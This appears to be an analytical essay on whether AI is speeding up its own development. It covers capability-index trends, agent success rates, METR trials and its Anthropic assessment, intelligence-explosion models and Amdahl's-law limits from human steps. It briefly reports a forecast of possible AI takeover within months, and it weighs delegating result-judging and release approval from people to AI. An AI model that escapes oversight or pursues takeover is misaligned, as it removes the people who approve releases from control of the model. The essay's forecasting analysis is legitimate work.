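A straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in task length. Among models with both measurements, a gain of about 5 ECI points goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that neither scale measures capability in equal units, as a thermometer does for temperature, and that claims about exponential growth therefore have no firm basis. This is a good objection to claims about the shape of a single curve. It has less force against a change of slope that appears on both scales at about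 the same time, although both rely on much the same kind of test.

Epoch AI found one exception to the acceleration, on a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools. Developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work, but there was also only a year of earlier test data to compare against.

### Success on tasks inside a laboratory

OpenAI has published figures on real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026 and subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often its agents complete tasks without help:

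| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

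These figures can show rapid growth or almost none, depending on the success rate used. Both estimates below use lines through the middle of each band and assume that the odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of task length. The task length at which agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

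The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, relies on the 80% figure. He estimates it at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, and calculates that forecasts based on benchmarks overstate OpenAI's figure 33-fold. Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and they can take up to ten times as long as someone who already knows it. Some requests also fail because they are too vague for anyone to complete or because a tool breaks, which lowers the success rate on short tasks however good the model is. Naam adjusted for these failures, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. His figures are good evidence that people can't yet leave agents unsupervised for long, but weaker evidence that the agents have stopped improving.

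An agent's success rate also differs from how much it speeds up research. Suppose a task takes a researcher 180 minutes, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes 30. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the failed tasks from scratch, the average time per task falls to 127 minutes, a speed-up of 1.4. If handing over and checking take 83 minutes, the agent saves no time on average.

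Measures of activity are an even weaker guide. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Yet researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

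### Trials with developers and researchers

Randomised trials are the cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up work. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

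METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The figures probably understate the time saved, because some developers would no longer take part if they had to work without AI, and others didn't submit the tasks they most wanted to use it for. As the tools improve, fewer developers will agree to work without them, which will make their effect harder to measure. No comparable trial covers the agents of late 2026.

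*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgement separately from coding. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. They chose experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. The best models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the best models ten months earlier were about a quarter as efficient as the experts.

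TasteVal is strong evidence that models can choose experiments well, but only for cases where someone else has set the question and the models get a score quickly. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than models at recognising promising ideas, though one had no confidence that this would last.

Models do less well where people have already found the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 recorded improvements had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates, with high uncertainty, that people spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. These results do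 not conflict with TasteVal's, because both models are older than the one tested there.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the broadest measurement so far. Over eleven weeks, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

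The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. On those figures, the ECI would have grown 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

Staff thought the effect on their own work was much larger. Those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, which is reasonable given what developers believed in its 2025 trial. But the two figures could both be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the speed of the rest, the work overall would go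 twice as fast.

The estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices and falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may have looked faster partly because it was catching up with the leaders. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check whether AI caused the acceleration. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

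AI had probably begun to speed up AI development noticeably at one leading company by October 2026. Even a doubling of the pace would not mean that the pace will keep doubling.

### When growth feeds itself

Economists have a simple model for the loop that Good described in 1965. Let A be software capability, measured as how much useful AI work a fixed stock of computers can do, and let R be all the research done so far. Better software comes from more research, but ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones:

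A = R^r

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that the speed of research is proportional to A. Each doubling of A requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and researchers do it at twice the speed. The length of each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore:

2^(1/r) / 2

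At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much and takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 3rd | 4.8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
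| 5th | 3.8 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| 10th | 2.1 | 6.0 | 86.9 |

Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take a little over three years at r = 1.2 and almost 27 years at r = 0.7. But r can't stay at 1.2 indefinitely, because that would give infinitely many doublings within 55 months. Software efficiency must have some limit, and r would fall below 1 as software approached it.

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. The table assumes a fixed stock of computers, but the real stock is growing quickly. If more computers mean proportionally more AI researchers, software eventually grows at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing power. At r = 0.7, software would grow 2.3 times as fast as computing power, compared with 0.7 times as fast if people did the research and their effort grew only as fast as computing power. Feedback too weak to cause an explosion could therefore more than triple the rate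 of progress.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. They concluded that fully automating AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but probably not more than ten.

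That range includes every column of the table. Researchers have to infer r from how fast software improved as research effort grew. They disagree about how to count that effort, and a small error matters when r is close to 1. Computing power for experiments was also growing along with the number of researchers. If an estimate attributes progress that needed both to the researchers alone, it will be too high for a world in which only the number of AI researchers grows.

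### Whether computing power for experiments is a bottleneck

Better software can supply more AI researchers from the same computers, but it doesn't supply more computers on which to run their experiments. The effect depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important at the start, and the amount of thinking then rises a hundredfold while computing power for experiments stays the same:

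| How well thinking replaces experiments | Research output |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 50.5 times as much |
| Moderately (elasticity of substitution 1) | 10 times |
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 2 times |

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarcer input caps output no matter how much of the other is available, so a sharp acceleration from software alone would soon stop.

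Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on four AI companies. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which implies no real bottleneck. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, the estimate fell to about zero, which implies a severe bottleneck. Because the result depended on this assumption, the data could not settle the dispute.

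Those who expect a bottleneck argue that some ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, so researchers need tests that use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) called computing power a gating factor that may become more important as others diminish. But researchers can use less of it by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones sooner and choosing better ones. Using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, is worth as much as having 2.3 times as much of it. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in the conclusion.

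A survey of OpenAI's researchers provides a rough check. To keep their coding agents for three months, researchers typically said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In the table's moderate case, losing 30% of computing power cuts output by 16%, so a team willing to make that trade must think agents raise its output by about 20%. The answer about staff implies about 29%. Both gains are far below a doubling, though the answers are hypothetical and METR (2026) has criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey because people judge such effects badly.

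### The steps that people keep

Work that AI doesn't speed up limits the total, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Take a research project that lasts 100 working days. People spend 10 days choosing the goal, 70 writing code and running experiments, 15 judging the results and 5 deciding whether to release the model. If AI does each delegated step ten times as fast, the project takes:

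| Steps delegated to AI | Days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.0 |
| Code and experiments | 37 | 2.7 |
| Also judging results | 23.5 | 4.3 |
| Also choosing goals | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| Also approving release | 10 | 10.0 |

If AI takes over only the code and experiments, the project can't go more than 3.3 times faster, however fast the AI is. The human steps used to take up 30% of the project's time and now take up 81%, so further progress depends mostly on them. Similarly, AlphaEvolve sped up one part of Gemini's training, which shortened the whole by a smaller proportion. Waiting for a large training run to finish also counts as a fixed step, even though nobody is working.

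In September 2026, people at OpenAI still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release models. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. That puts the company near the second row of the table, but its agents often fail or need help, so its actual speed-up on those steps is well short of tenfold.

Each further row transfers part of the selection from people to AI systems. The time saved is worthwhile only if the new evaluator is good enough. Suppose an AI judge approves some projects that turn out to be worthless and have to start again. With judging delegated, each attempt takes 23.5 days, so if more than 36% of attempts fail this way, the average project takes longer than the 37 days it would take with people judging. That assumes someone eventually notices the failures. If nobody does, the developer records a faster pace while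 building on bad results.

Approving releases, by contrast, takes only 5 of the 100 days at the start but more than a third of the 14.5 days in the fourth row. People will therefore be most tempted to delegate it when everything else is already moving fast.

### How sharp an acceleration to expect

The best case for a sharp acceleration combines several recent results. The pace of progress at one company doubled, and AI seems to have accounted for most of the increase, before it could do research alone. AI's efficiency at choosing experiments has been doubling every three months, which weakens both the human and computing bottlenecks. People who had been sceptical now expect faster progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Christiano had argued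 that progress stays smooth when developers select for usefulness throughout. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress soon and possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

These forecasts are not independent evidence, since many of them changed in response to the same METR assessment, and most of the evidence behind it is secret. The case against growth feeding itself starts with the public record. Progress sped up in 2024 and then held a steady rate for nearly two years while companies used more and more AI, as one would expect if AI's help were only just making up for ideas becoming harder to find. Agents also remain unreliable on everyday work, and the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer. A good part of Anthropic's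 acceleration may also come from catching up and from higher spending, neither of which feeds on itself.

Feedback could have been present all along but too weak to detect. When AI did 5% of the research, even a large improvement in AI barely changed the total, and AI's contribution became substantial only in 2026. The steady trend before then is therefore poor evidence about what happens next, and the two November records are more interesting as a result. But the pace can also jump once as AI takes over existing tasks and then stop rising, whatever the value of r. A doubling observed over one year fits that explanation as well as it fits compounding.

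The next year should help to separate them. The ECI record is now 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2. At the old pace, it would reach about 181 by May 2027 and 188 by November. At twice that pace, it would reach about 188 by May and 202 by November. The gap of about 7 points in May would be only a little larger than the usual scatter around the trend, but the gap of about 14 points in November would be easy to see. Evidence of compounding would also require doubling times to be shorter in the second half of the year than in the first, on scores that include companies' unreleased models.
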